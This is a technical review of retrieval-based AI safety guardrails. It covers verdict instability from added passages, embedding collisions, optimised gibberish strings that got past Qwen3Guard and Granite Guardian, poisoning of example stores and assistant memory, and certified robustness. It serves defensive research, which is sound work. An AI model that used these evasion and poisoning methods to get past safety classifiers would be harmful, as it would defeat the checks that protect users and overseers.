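Extra text can change a guardrail's verdict even if it contains nothing about what to block. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compared five guardrails' verdicts on 6,795 harmful queries before and after adding five Wikipedia passages to each query, as a chatbot that looks up documents would. Three of the guardrails were versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, and two were OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models with a classification prompt.

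The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on queries and 8.4% of verdicts on chatbots' replies. About 72% of the changed query verdicts had been correct. The researchers checked a sample of 150 changed reply verdicts by hand and found that 64% had changed for the worse. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on queries, changing 24% of its verdicts. About nine in ten of those changes were from right to wrong, so the passages made it miss roughly 19 more of every 100 harmful queries.

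These passages were unlabelled encyclopaedia text, and the guardrail had to judge them along with the request. The experiment therefore tested how consistent a decision stage's verdicts are when irrelevant text surrounds the request. It did not test a guardrail's own retrieval step, and a classifier trained to read retrieved examples, like Class-RAG's, might do better or worse.

Adding just one passage caused most of the changes, and randomly chosen passages caused many too, so neither length nor relevance explains much of the effect. On harmless queries, the passages changed about 14% of verdicts, and two-thirds of those changes corrected false alarms. The passages apparently made the guardrails more likely to return "safe" whatever the query, much as random entries did in Sun and Zhang's test.

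Two simple remedies did little. Letting the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer reduced the share of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points for queries and 1.5 for replies. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents made several of them change their verdicts less often, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes on queries made the verdict worse.

### Why these tests give only a lower bound

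In these experiments, no one searched for the wording or examples that would do the most damage. Liao and colleagues used one rewording per question, and She and colleagues took whatever passages the search returned. An attacker can try many wordings, including the ordinary one, and keep the best. For the same guardrail and harmful goals, the best attack must therefore succeed at least as often as ordinary requests do.

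An ordinary test can reveal a weakness but not how far an attacker could exploit it. An informed attacker might look for text whose embedding nearly matches that of a harmless stored example, or change the store itself. The bound also applies only to the system tested, so the 10.9% from Wikipedia passages doesn't establish anything definite about ADRAG or kNNGuard.

The misleading run doesn't give an upper bound either. The tester changes the examples but leaves the request in its original words, while an attacker can also word the request to mislead the decision stage. On the other hand, the tester may supply some examples that no wording of the request would retrieve.

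After a real attack succeeds, the tester can also replay the same input with oracle retrieval. If the guardrail blocks it, the attack probably worked by changing which examples the guardrail retrieved. If the guardrail still allows it, the wording also gets past the decision stage, so repairing retrieval wouldn't have stopped the attack.

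## Can texts with different meanings receive nearly the same embedding?

Encoders sometimes give texts with clearly different meanings nearly the same embedding by accident, and an attacker who knows the encoder can make this happen on purpose. Such a pair is called an embedding collision. The opposite is a missed match, where two texts mean the same thing but their embeddings are far apart.

Both problems can make a guardrail retrieve the wrong examples. The label on the stored example determines which error is likely to follow:

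| Problem | Stored example labelled "allow" | Stored example labelled "block" |
|---|---|---|
| Collision: a request with a different meaning lands next to the example | The guardrail may miss a harmful request | The guardrail may refuse a harmless request |
| Missed match: a request with the same meaning lands far from the example | The guardrail may refuse a harmless request | The guardrail may miss a harmful request |

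Ordinary rewording is enough to cause missed matches. Collisions also occur in ordinary text, but the most extreme ones come from deliberate attacks.

### Accidental collisions

Encoders often fail to separate requests that are on the same topic but ask for opposite things. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which contradict each other but have a high cosine similarity. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested embedding models on sentences with small edits that changed their meaning. The models made errors about three times as often on negation as on replacing a word with a more general one. One model, sentence-t5-large, did well on every type of edit, so the problem depends on the encoder.

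In the toy store, the question "How can I read my partner's messages in secret?" has the label "block". Someone might ask, "How can I stop my partner reading my messages in secret?", which uses most of the same words. If the two embeddings are as similar as their wording, a guardrail with k = 1 will refuse someone trying to protect their privacy.

A stricter similarity threshold may not solve this. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) examines semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new query's embedding is close enough to an old one's. The similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped, so any threshold would accept some wrong matches or reject some right ones. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) argues that this type of matching works because similar texts get similar embeddings, but that the same property makes collisions easier to find. A guardrail's retrieval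 step also depends on that property.

### Deliberate collisions

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) described semantic collisions, which are unrelated texts that a model judges to be similar. They called these the inverse of adversarial examples, which are nearly identical texts that a model judges differently. They assumed an attacker with white-box access and tested models for four tasks, including finding documents and recognising paraphrases.

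The test most like a retrieval step attacked a system that suggests replies in a conversation. The system embeds the conversation and each possible reply separately, then picks the reply with the highest score. For 99.8% of 1,000 conversations, the attack produced an irrelevant text that ranked first. Most of these texts were obvious gibberish. When Song and colleagues also required the texts to score as plausible under a language model, they still ranked first in 86.0% of conversations.

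This system scored replies by the dot product of the two embeddings, which grows with the embeddings' lengths as well as their similarity in direction. Some of the irrelevant texts may have scored high because their embeddings were long. A guardrail that uses cosine similarity wouldn't have that weakness, so the 99.8% may be too high for it.

Two of the other tasks used models that read both texts together instead of comparing embeddings, and these models failed too. On pairs of questions from Quora, the model accepted 97.3% of the gibberish texts as paraphrases. In a search of news articles, inserting a gibberish sentence moved about half of a set of irrelevant articles from around rank 1,000 into the top ten. The more natural-looking sentences did this for only 12%.

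Gibberish collisions are easy to filter out by perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. Song and colleagues found that a perplexity threshold that caught 90% of them discarded at most about 5% of real texts. Catching 90% of the natural-looking collisions meant discarding between 14% and 95% of real texts, depending on the dataset.

The attacks also depended on the model. Between 39 and 77% of the collisions still worked on a second model built from the same pretrained model as the first. None worked when the researchers moved them from a model based on BERT to one based on RoBERTa, but they tried only that one pair.

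### How far can a stored entry's score move?

Geometry gives a limit on how differently two texts can behave in a search. Let $Q$ and $Q^*$ be the embeddings of two texts, both of length 1, and let $c$ be their cosine similarity. The square of the distance between them is

$$\|Q-Q^*\|^2=\|Q\|^2+\|Q^*\|^2-2\,Q\cdot Q^*=2-2c$$

so the distance is $\varepsilon=\sqrt{2-2c}$. Now take any stored entry with an embedding $A$ of length 1. Its similarity to the two texts differs by $(Q-Q^*)\cdot A$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product can't be larger than the product of the two lengths, so

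$$|Q\cdot A-Q^*\cdot A|\le\varepsilon$$

This limit applies to every entry in the store, including entries that the attacker has never seen.

With c = 0.98, no score can change by more than √0.04 = 0.20. Suppose a guardrail uses RAR's rule and rejects any request whose similarity to a flagged example is above 0.60. The harmful request in the toy store scored 0.81 against the example about a stranger's password. A second text with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to that request must score at least 0.61 against the same example, so the guardrail will also reject it.

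With c = 0.85, the limit is √0.30, or about 0.55. The second text could score as low as 0.26, so the rule could reject or allow it. A tighter calculation is possible. If the first text scores $s$, the lowest possible score for the second is

$$sc-\sqrt{(1-s^2)(1-c^2)}$$

which comes to 0.38 here. That is still well below the threshold, so knowing that c is 0.85 isn't enough to predict the verdict.

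Rankings are even harder to guarantee, because one entry's score can fall while another's rises. The top entry is certain to stay first only if it leads the second by more than $2\varepsilon$, which is 0.40 for c = 0.98 and 1.10 for c = 0.85. In the toy store the lead is 0.02 (0.81 against 0.79), so c would have to be above 0.99995 to guarantee the same top result.

The ranking can still stay the same without a guarantee, because stored entries with similar embeddings tend to have scores that rise and fall together. The gap between two entries' scores can change by at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the entries. If the entries have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to each other, that limits the change to about 0.24 when c = 0.85, instead of 1.10. A tester who finds two texts with a similarity of 0.85 therefore has to run the search on both and compare the results.

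### Meaningless strings that retrieve the same entries

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026), in *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)*, made this comparison for up to 500 ordinary queries per benchmark. They used an automated search to produce a meaningless string of characters for each query. The search optimized only for similarity between the string's embedding and the query's, without access to the stored entries, their labels, the retrieval results or any guardrail's verdicts. The researchers then ran the finished strings through the retriever.

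Their main measure, preservation, is the share of strings that retrieved the entry ranked first for the original query. They calculated it separately for rank one and for the top five. As a control, they tested random strings made from the same kinds of characters.

| Task | Encoder | Average cosine similarity | Preserved at rank one | Preserved in top five | Random strings, rank one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
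| Identifying what a user wants (CLINC150) | BGE-base | 0.852 | 89.1% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Choosing a software tool (BFCL) | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.915 | 82.4% | 99.1% | 1.2% |
| Finding scientific papers (SciFact) | BGE-base | 0.826 | 53.0% | 80.2% | 0.0% |
| Searching past conversations (LongMemEval) | BGE-base | 0.820 | 62.2% | 90.7% | 0.2% |
| Searching past conversations (LongMemEval) | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.793 | 37.7% | 64.7% | 2.6% |

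The random strings show that these results weren't luck. In another control, Gupta and colleagues shuffled the pieces of each finished string. On the first task in the table, shuffling reduced preservation at rank one from 89.1% to 22.5%, so the order of the pieces mattered as well as the choice of characters.

The first row also shows how loose the geometric limit is. At an average cosine similarity of 0.852, a score could in theory change by about 0.54, yet nearly nine in ten strings retrieved the same top entry. About 80% of the strings were less similar to that entry than the original query was, but it still came first for 89% of them, presumably because the competing entries didn't gain enough similarity to overtake it.

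Cosine similarity is also a poor way to compare encoders. On CLINC150, the strings for GTE-large had an average similarity of 0.891 to their queries, but only 53.2% retrieved the same top entry as their query. For Jina v5 Nano, the average similarity was lower, at 0.778, but 90.1% retrieved the same top entry. One reason is that similarity scores fall in different ranges for different encoders. Random strings had an average similarity to the queries of 0.50 with BGE-base and 0.11 with Jina. A tester therefore can't use the same similarity threshold to define a collision for every encoder.

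Larger encoders didn't solve the problem. On CLINC150, preservation at rank one was 82.7% with Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter encoder and 92.6% with the 8-billion-parameter version. Producing the strings took only 5 to 15 seconds per query on average on one data-centre GPU.

The attacker needs to know the encoder, or at least guess it well. When Gupta and colleagues tried strings made for one of their three main text encoders on the other two, at most 19% retrieved the same top entry, and often far fewer did. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* reports strong transfer between encoders for its attack on semantic caches, so poor transfer isn't a general rule. Hiding the encoder may not help for long, because Garra and colleagues could often identify one from its search results.

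### Getting past a guardrail and keeping the retrieval

Gupta and colleagues also tested harmful queries. They sent both the original query and its meaningless string to a text guardrail, then ran the string through a separate retriever. They counted a success only if the guardrail blocked the original but allowed the string, and the string's top result belonged to the same category of harm as the original's. The denominator of the success rate is the number of original queries that the guardrail blocked.

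With the guardrail Qwen3Guard-8B, the rate was 41 to 60% on harmful queries from SALAD-Bench and 66 to 82% on those from PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on the encoder. IBM's guardrail, Granite Guardian, did somewhat better, with rates of 36 to 49% and 55 to 63%. It blocked 14 to 27% of the strings, while Qwen3Guard blocked at most 2%.

These rates are for a match in category, which is easier than retrieving the same entry. The random-string results for retrieval cover only harmless tasks, where the entry had to match exactly. A random string would retrieve the right category by chance more often than the exact entry, so chance may account for part of the joint success rate.

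The study tested a text guardrail that ran beside a retriever and did no retrieval itself. A guardrail that looked up labelled examples using the same encoder would probably have retrieved the same "block" examples for each string as for the original query. A vote among those examples would then have blocked the string, even though it was unreadable.

An attacker who wants to fool a guardrail with a retrieval step needs the opposite kind of collision, in which a harmful request's embedding is close to that of a harmless example. The request must also remain clear enough for the protected model to act on, and a meaningless string contains no readable request. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Song and colleagues tested such requests. Their results show that similar embeddings don't guarantee similar meanings, but the 89% isn't an attack success rate against a guardrail like kNNGuard or Class-RAG.

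A collision would probably damage RAR more than Class-RAG, because RAR decides from similarity alone, while Class-RAG's classifier might still detect the harm in the request.

### Defences against collisions

A ready-made gibberish detector stopped all the meaningless strings, reducing the joint success rate to zero, and wrongly rejected 1.0 to 4.4% of the natural queries. But the test was static, because nobody had designed the strings to look natural. Song and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker could produce more natural-looking text, but with a lower success rate, though that evidence comes from older models.

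Another option is to add a reranker, a model that reads the query together with each retrieved entry and reorders the entries. With one reranker, preservation at rank one on CLINC150 fell from 89.1% to 1.8%. Accuracy on ordinary queries also fell, from 93.6% to 58.8%, so this reranker would be a poor choice for that task. For finding scientific papers, the drop was much smaller (60.0% to 59.3%). However, the strings targeted only the encoder. Song and colleagues had already fooled models that read both texts together by attacking them directly, so a test of a reranker should include attacks on the reranker.

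Checking the retrieved results can also help. Gupta and colleagues selected 50 captions of sexual images that a guardrail had blocked, but whose corresponding meaningless strings it had allowed. They used these strings to search a collection of 10,000 images, half of them harmless distractors. The top result was a sexual image in 45 cases. A vision model then described each top result, and the same guardrail flagged 38 of the 50 descriptions. A second check after retrieval would therefore have caught most of the content, but not all.

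### Apple's NeuralHash

The closest precedent in a widely distributed product is Apple's plan, announced in August 2021, to scan photos that users upload to iCloud for known child sexual abuse material. The plan relied on perceptual hashing, which turns an image into a short code that should stay the same or nearly the same if someone resizes or compresses the image.

Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn each image into an embedding of 128 numbers. It then divides the embedding space with 96 fixed planes and records which side of each plane the embedding is on, giving a 96-bit code. The system compares this code with those in a database of known material. The system resembles a guardrail that stores only "block" examples and allows any input that doesn't closely match one.

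Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) reported that by 18 August, outsiders had reverse-engineered the algorithm and published two images with the same code. A day later, Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) described two more pairs, both of unaltered images, in the public image collection ImageNet.

In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues then tested deliberate collisions. They extracted the network from a Mac and used 20,580 photos of dogs as a stand-in for the secret database. They tried to alter 10,000 unrelated images so that each had the same code as one of the dog photos, and succeeded with 90.8%. Most of the altered images had patches of colour, some conspicuous but many hard to notice. An attacker could use such collisions to make innocent users look guilty. Struppek and colleagues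 also showed that small changes could stop a photo from matching its original code, which would let illegal images through.

These were white-box attacks. *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) found that NeuralHash and two similar systems, PhotoDNA and PDQ, resisted black-box attacks under realistic constraints. But attackers could realistically get white-box access to NeuralHash, because Apple had put the network on its customers' devices.

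According to the news site 9to5Mac, Apple replied that people had analysed a generic version, not the final one for iCloud. It also pointed to later checks. In its security review, Apple (2021) explained that it would act only after an account had about 30 matches. A second, independent hash on its servers would then check the images, and human reviewers would look at any that remained. The technology blog Educated Guesswork noted that the second hash wasn't in Apple's first announcement.

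Apple had also measured accidental matches by comparing 100 million ordinary photos with the real database, and found three. To be cautious, it assumed a false match rate of one in a million and set the threshold at 30 so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. That calculation covers only accidental matches. Somebody who deliberately plants 30 altered images on a person's phone can exceed the threshold, which is why Apple included the second hash.

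Later tests found many more accidental collisions among photos of faces. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, ran NeuralHash on 202,599 unaltered photos of celebrity faces and found 12 collisions between clearly different photos. They found none in an equally large set of images without people. Apple reproduced all their results.

This doesn't directly contradict Apple's figure of three in 100 million. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for a match between any two of their photos, about 20.5 billion pairs, and found roughly one collision per 1.7 billion pairs. Apple compared each photo only with the database. The more entries a database has, the more chances each new photo has of colliding with one of them. If the rate for faces stayed the same, a new portrait would match something in a database of a million portraits about 0.06% of the time.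 A guardrail's store also grows as developers add examples, so a false refusal rate measured on a small store may rise.

NeuralHash also missed matches. The celebrity photos included at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates, and about 65% of these didn't get the same code. That share ranged from 47% to 77% when the researchers blurred the photos in various ways. They counted only identical codes as matches. Accepting nearly identical codes would have found more of the duplicates but caused more false matches. The photos were mostly frontal portraits, which may not represent the images the system was meant to find. Apple has withdrawn the scanning plan, but NeuralHash is still on its devices.

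Apple's safeguard of waiting for 30 matches wouldn't work for a text guardrail, which has to judge each request as it arrives. A second, independent encoder is more practical, because collisions often don't carry over between encoders. But an attacker who knew both encoders could look for a text that fools both. Apple made this harder by keeping its second hash on its own servers, where outsiders couldn't copy it.

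## What can an attacker do by adding or relabelling stored examples?

An attacker who can change the example store can add mislabelled examples that resemble a planned request, or relabel existing examples. The guardrail then retrieves the mislabelled examples and uses them like any others, so the attacker doesn't need to word the request cleverly. This attack, called store poisoning, doesn't change the model's weights, and its effects last until somebody finds and removes the bad entries.

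An attacker might place "allow" examples near harmful requests to let them through, or "block" examples near harmless requests to get them refused. The second attack could make a product refuse every question about a medical topic, and a developer facing enough complaints might loosen the guardrail for everyone. A similar attack exists for systems that look up documents to answer questions. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a single planted "blocker" document that makes such a system refuse one particular query.

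### Routes into the store

User reports are the route most open to outsiders. ADRAG adds a reported query to its store only if all the query's labels agree, so an outsider who reports one chooses the text but usually not the label. They can still report harmless questions that closely resemble harmful ones and will correctly be labelled "allow". In the toy store, a stream of questions about recovering one's own email account would gradually surround the request about an ex's email with "allow" examples. The agreement rule wouldn't prevent this, because it checks each query's labels but not the balance of examples in the store.

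Guo and colleagues also record the source, time and confidence score of each new entry. These records would let staff find every entry from the same source as a bad one, but they wouldn't stop a bad entry from being added.

A guardrail that learns from its own traffic may run without human review. In Membrane's live tests, a reviewer model labelled each interaction, and other components then selected what to store. When Choi and colleagues replaced the reviewer's labels with the true ones, the final F1 score changed by at most 1.6 points for any attack on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful prompts. The reviewer was therefore accurate on ordinary jailbreaks, but nobody in those tests tried to fool it.

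When an AI assistant's long-term memory is written automatically, an attacker can add false entries without having access to the memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who controls a document that the assistant reads and uses it to try to make the assistant store a false fact about its user. This worked in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant, storing 15 of 200 false memories intended to change what an agent does. When a separate program managed the memory, the whole attack, from the document to the changed behaviour in a later conversation, succeeded in 41 to 74% of the tests on conversational behaviour.

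Those rates don't carry over to guardrails. An assistant's memory is supposed to accept what it learns about the user, while a guardrail's store holds judgements about harm and can have stricter checks. But a guardrail's developers can't assume the store is safe just because outsiders have no password for it.

Sangfor's updating system requires human review before it changes the guardrail. It clusters unfamiliar messages and sends a cluster to reviewers only when it has at least 30 members. The reviewers decide whether the cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. An attacker could easily send 30 similar messages, but would still have to mislead the reviewers. Ming and colleagues put the human effort at about two hours per threat. Their system retrains a model instead of editing a store, but people could review changes to a store in the same way.

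A store built from public datasets inherits whatever is in them, including any examples an attacker has planted. Chen and colleagues at Meta happened to reduce this risk when they built Class-RAG's main store by keeping only the most central prompt of each cluster, about one in nine of the training prompts. For a later store they also discarded clusters with a single member, which would remove isolated, unusual prompts. An attacker who planted a group of similar prompts would have a better chance of getting one into the store.

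Insiders can skip all these checks. So can anyone who steals an insider's credentials.

### How many entries does it take?

For a plain vote, the answer is simple arithmetic. Suppose k = 5 and the five nearest neighbours of a harmful request are all labelled "block". An attacker adds entries labelled "allow" that are closer to the request than any of them. Each new entry enters the top five and pushes out the most distant neighbour:

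| "Allow" entries added | Votes to block | Votes to allow | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | Block |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Block |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Block |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Allow |

An attacker needs three entries to reverse the verdict. The rest of the store doesn't affect it, so three are enough whether the store holds a hundred examples or a million.

More generally, let $s_a$ be the number of votes for the winning label and $s_b$ the number for the other. A new entry can add one vote to the losing side and remove one from the winning side, so it narrows the gap by at most two. Relabelling a neighbour does the same. Deleting a neighbour also changes at most one vote, because the next nearest entry takes its place. The verdict is therefore safe against any mixture of $m$ such changes if

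$$m\le\left\lceil\frac{s_a-s_b}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A 5–0 vote tolerates two changes, a 4–1 vote tolerates one, and a 3–2 vote tolerates none. In the toy store with k = 3, the request about the ex's email has a 2–1 vote for "block". A single new "allow" example with a similarity of 0.75 would push out the partner's messages (0.70) and reverse the verdict.

Weighting votes by closeness removes this protection. kNNGuard uses 13 neighbours, so changing six would not overturn a unanimous vote if all votes counted equally. But it weights each vote by 1 divided by its distance from the request. Suppose all 13 neighbours are labelled "block" and have a similarity of 0.80 to the request, which gives each a weight of 5. An attacker adds one "allow" entry with a similarity of 0.99, which has a weight of 100 and displaces one of the 13. The remaining 12 "block" votes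 total 60, so the "block" share falls from 1 to 0.375, and the request passes at a cut-off of 0.5. Developers could prevent this by capping the weight of any single vote.

Under RAR's rule, blocking a harmless request is easier than letting a harmful one through. An attacker can block a harmless request by adding one flagged document near it. To let a harmful request through by adding documents, the attacker has to push every flagged document out of the top k, which takes k unflagged documents that are closer to the request.

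### What changes with a fixed quota?

Class-RAG always retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. An attacker can add a thousand "safe" entries around a harmful request, and the classifier will still receive two unsafe examples, because each entry is ranked only against others with the same label. Counting labels would always produce a 2–2 tie, so the classifier has to compare the request with the content of the examples.

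To replace all four examples, the attacker needs four new entries, two with each label. The two "unsafe" entries could be correctly labelled examples of some other harm, which would be weaker evidence for blocking this request.

Relabelling one stored example can change two of the four retrieved examples, while adding an example can change only one. If the attacker changes the label of the nearest unsafe example to "safe", the next nearest unsafe example takes its place in the unsafe pair. If the relabelled example is close enough, it also replaces a genuine safe example in the safe pair.

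A quota limits how much of the evidence an attacker can change with entries of a single label. Unlike the formula for a plain vote, it doesn't give a safe number of changes, because a trained classifier might change its verdict because of one misleading example.

### Flipping every label in Class-RAG's store

Chen and colleagues at Meta reversed every label in Class-RAG's main store, removed the written explanations, and ran the classifier on test prompts from the same dataset. They were testing whether the classifier would follow changes to the store, not simulating an attack.

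| True label | Prompts | Wrong with the original store | Verdicts changed by the flipped store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8,184 | 3 | 8,142 became "unsafe" (99.5%) |
| Unsafe | 9,076 | 0 | 1,115 became "safe" (12.3%) |

The stored examples almost completely determined the verdict on safe prompts but had much less influence on unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety training of Llama 3, the model underneath the classifier. Llama 3 was already trained to recognise unsafe content, so an example that labels such content safe often doesn't change the verdict. They list this as a weakness to fix, because developers also need stored examples to correct false alarms.

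A complete flip is far more than most attackers could manage, but 12.3% isn't an upper limit on the harm that poisoning could let through. The classifier was trained on this dataset and caught every unsafe test prompt before the flip, so it hardly needed the stored examples. It did badly on I2P++'s unfamiliar prompts until the developers added suitable examples. For a new kind of harm that the model doesn't recognise by itself, false "safe" labels would probably change many more verdicts.

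Removing the explanations also made the false labels more believable. An attacker who changed only a label would leave an explanation that doesn't match it, and a simple consistency check could detect the contradiction.

### Poisoning Membrane

Choi and colleagues came closer to a realistic attack. They built a clean store from 80 harmful prompts and 80 harmless counterparts, then added false entries at rates of 10% and 20%. One attacker controlled the feedback that the system learns from but couldn't see inside it, so every false entry had to pass through the normal writing process. The other knew the exact format of the cells and wrote them straight into the store.

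Each attacker tried both aims in separate tests, and the clean results differed slightly between tests. In the last two rows, the system gave unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight.

| Attacker and poison rate | Blocking aim: false refusals | Letting-through aim: attack success | Letting-through aim: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 10.8% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Feedback only, 10% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
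| Feedback only, 20% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Direct writing, 10% | 22.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Direct writing, 20% | 32.1% | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| Direct writing, 10%, low weight | 10.0% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Direct writing, 20%, low weight | 10.8% | 2.1% | 5.8% |

In the worst case, poisoning raised the false refusal rate from 10.8% to 32.1%. The attack success rate never exceeded 2.5%. Even poisoning meant to let harmful content through mostly increased false refusals.

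The low attack success rate is weaker evidence than it looks. With a clean store, only 2.1% of the harmful requests in this test got through. In the main experiments on the same benchmark, 22.3% got through after PAP rewrote them in persuasive language. The poisoning test therefore seems to have used requests that were easy for the guard to block. False "safe" entries might help an attacker more when the request is already close to passing.

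The attacker with direct access to the store also got no more harmful requests through than the attacker limited to feedback (2.1% against 2.5% at the higher poison rate). The reported percentages fit a test of 240 requests, which would make the difference a single request. Still, write access should be a large advantage, so the result suggests that Choi and colleagues didn't find the best way to use it.

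They explain the low attack success rate partly by how rarely the system used the poison. Poisoned cells made up 2.3 to 9.2% of retrievals, and the critic, the model that discards irrelevant cells, removed 33 to 44% of them. These retrieval figures are more likely a share of all retrieved cells than of requests, because poison that appeared for only 9.2% of requests couldn't have added 21 percentage points of false refusals. The system retrieves several cells for each request, so poison could have reached many more than 9.2% of requests.

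Choi and colleagues state that they didn't model an attacker who also has the guard's instructions and can write the "safe" side of a cell to exploit them, so the 2.5% doesn't cover that attacker. They leave the case to access control and monitoring. That is a reasonable limit for one study, but an insider who can write to the store may well be able to read the instructions too.

### The price of trusting new entries less

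Reducing the weight of unvetted entries kept poisoned cells from being retrieved in all four tests that used it and brought both error rates back to about their clean levels.

The arithmetic shows why. Membrane converts cosine similarity to a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the entry's weight $w$:

$$\text{score}=w\cdot\frac{1+\cos(u,v)}{2}$$

With w = 0.1, an unvetted cell can score at most 0.1, even if it matches the request perfectly. A vetted cell with w = 1 scores higher whenever its cosine similarity is above −0.8, which is almost always. The weighting therefore in effect bans unvetted entries, as long as the store has enough vetted ones to fill the results.

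A ban also keeps out useful new entries. Membrane's main attraction is that it can learn from an ongoing attack, as it did with PAP. If the system gave those new cells a weight of 0.1 until someone checked them, they would have no effect in the meantime, and the speed of the defence would depend on how quickly the reviewers worked.

A milder weight might be a better compromise. With w = 0.8, an unvetted cell with a cosine similarity of 0.9 would score 0.76 and rank below only vetted cells with a similarity above 0.52. It could still matter for a new kind of request that no vetted cell resembles, but poison aimed at such requests could also get through. Choi and colleagues tested only weights of 1 and 0.1.

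### Would a pure vote fail in the same direction?

False examples made Class-RAG and Membrane much more likely to block harmless requests than to allow harmful ones. Both use a language model that reads the request itself and has already learned to treat some content as harmful, so a false "safe" example has to outweigh that learning. A false "unsafe" example pushes a cautious model towards refusing a harmless request, and the model may have learned little that counters it.

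Another explanation, from Choi and colleagues, is that the guard treats retrieved cells as context rather than instructions. This can't be the full explanation, because the same guard followed the poisoned cells often enough to triple its false refusals.

Random entries made Sun and Zhang's moderation model more lenient, but language models don't always respond to added text this way. Material that explicitly warns of harm seems to make them stricter. An attacker could use both effects.

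In a plain vote, the number of entries needed to reverse a verdict depends only on the gap between the two sides, so reversing a 5–0 vote takes three entries whether or not the request is harmful. If developers flipped every stored label in a guardrail that uses a plain vote with an odd k, every verdict would reverse, compared with 12.3% of verdicts on unsafe prompts in Class-RAG. Poisoned entries that only annoy Membrane's users could therefore let harmful requests through a guardrail that only counts neighbours. This is inferred from the arithmetic, not measured, but it is a good reason not to apply Membrane's 2.5% to other designs.

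A developer can make the vote more cautious by lowering the cut-off for blocking, for example by blocking a request if two of its five neighbours are labelled "block". An attacker would then need four "allow" entries to let through a request with five "block" neighbours, but only two "block" entries to stop a harmless request with five "allow" neighbours.

### How many requests can a few entries affect?

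The vote calculation covers only one request. An attacker would prefer entries that are retrieved for many requests, including some they haven't seen. Research on search systems shows that very few entries can be enough for this, although the results depend heavily on the encoder.

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, planted passages in a collection of 2.6 million and counted how often at least one appeared in the top 20 results for unseen questions. With the Contriever encoder, a single planted passage appeared for 84% of the questions. With the DPR encoder, a single passage appeared for none of them, but at least one of 50 appeared for 19%. When 500 passages were planted, about 0.02% of the collection, every encoder they tested returned at least one of them for at least half of the questions.

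Passages made for one encoder almost never worked on another. They also had no effect on BM25, a search method that matches words instead of embeddings. A guardrail that used both kinds of search might be harder to poison, but an attacker who knew this could try to write passages that both would retrieve.

A more realistic attacker targets one subject. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, added ten passages to a collection of 8.8 million. With six of nine encoders, at least one of these passages reached the top 10 for more than half of the unseen queries about the subject, averaged over eight subjects. When they targeted a single known query, their passage ranked first every time with all nine encoders. With most encoders, even adding 100 passages put at least one in the top 10 for only 5 to 20% of unrelated queries.

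These attackers knew the encoder's weights but couldn't read the collection, and they didn't need to know the exact queries. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, used no information about queries at all. Their method took under two minutes per document and produced text that was harder to detect as unnatural.

Some differences between a guardrail's store and a large retrieval collection favour the attacker. In a store of a few thousand examples, a planted entry competes with fewer others than in a collection of millions, so it doesn't need to match a query as closely to be retrieved. The attacker may also care about only one kind of harm, which is the case where a small number of passages were retrieved for many queries.

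Other differences favour the defender. The search studies count an attack as successful when one planted passage appears in the results, but an attacker needs three planted entries to overturn a unanimous result in a plain vote with k = 5. Each entry must also get past whoever checks the store while carrying the false label the attacker wants, and many of the planted passages in the search studies contained obvious nonsense. Ben-Tov and Sharif made their passages more natural and kept most of the attack's success against a filter for unnatural text, but a person reviewing a "safe" example might still notice something odd.

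The search results also suggest that Membrane's test wasn't a worst case for retrieval. If the 20% poison rate is a share of the store, poisoned cells were retrieved less than half as often as they would have been by chance. An attacker who had optimised the cells for Membrane's encoder could probably have got them retrieved much more often.

### What can a certificate prove?

The tests above show only what particular attackers achieved. A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a verdict.

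Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved the limit given earlier for plain votes. The limit covers any mixture of added, changed and removed examples. It holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how good the encoder is, because even in the worst case each altered example changes only one vote.

A tester can turn this into a score called certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the guardrail gets right and is guaranteed to keep getting right after a given number of entries are poisoned. Suppose a guardrail with k = 5 correctly blocks 100 harmful requests, with votes of 5–0 for 60 of them, 4–1 for 25 and 3–2 for 15. Its certified accuracy on these requests is 85% against one poisoned entry, 60% against two and 0% against three. The guardrail may still block the requests with 3–2 votes in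 a real attack, but this isn't guaranteed.

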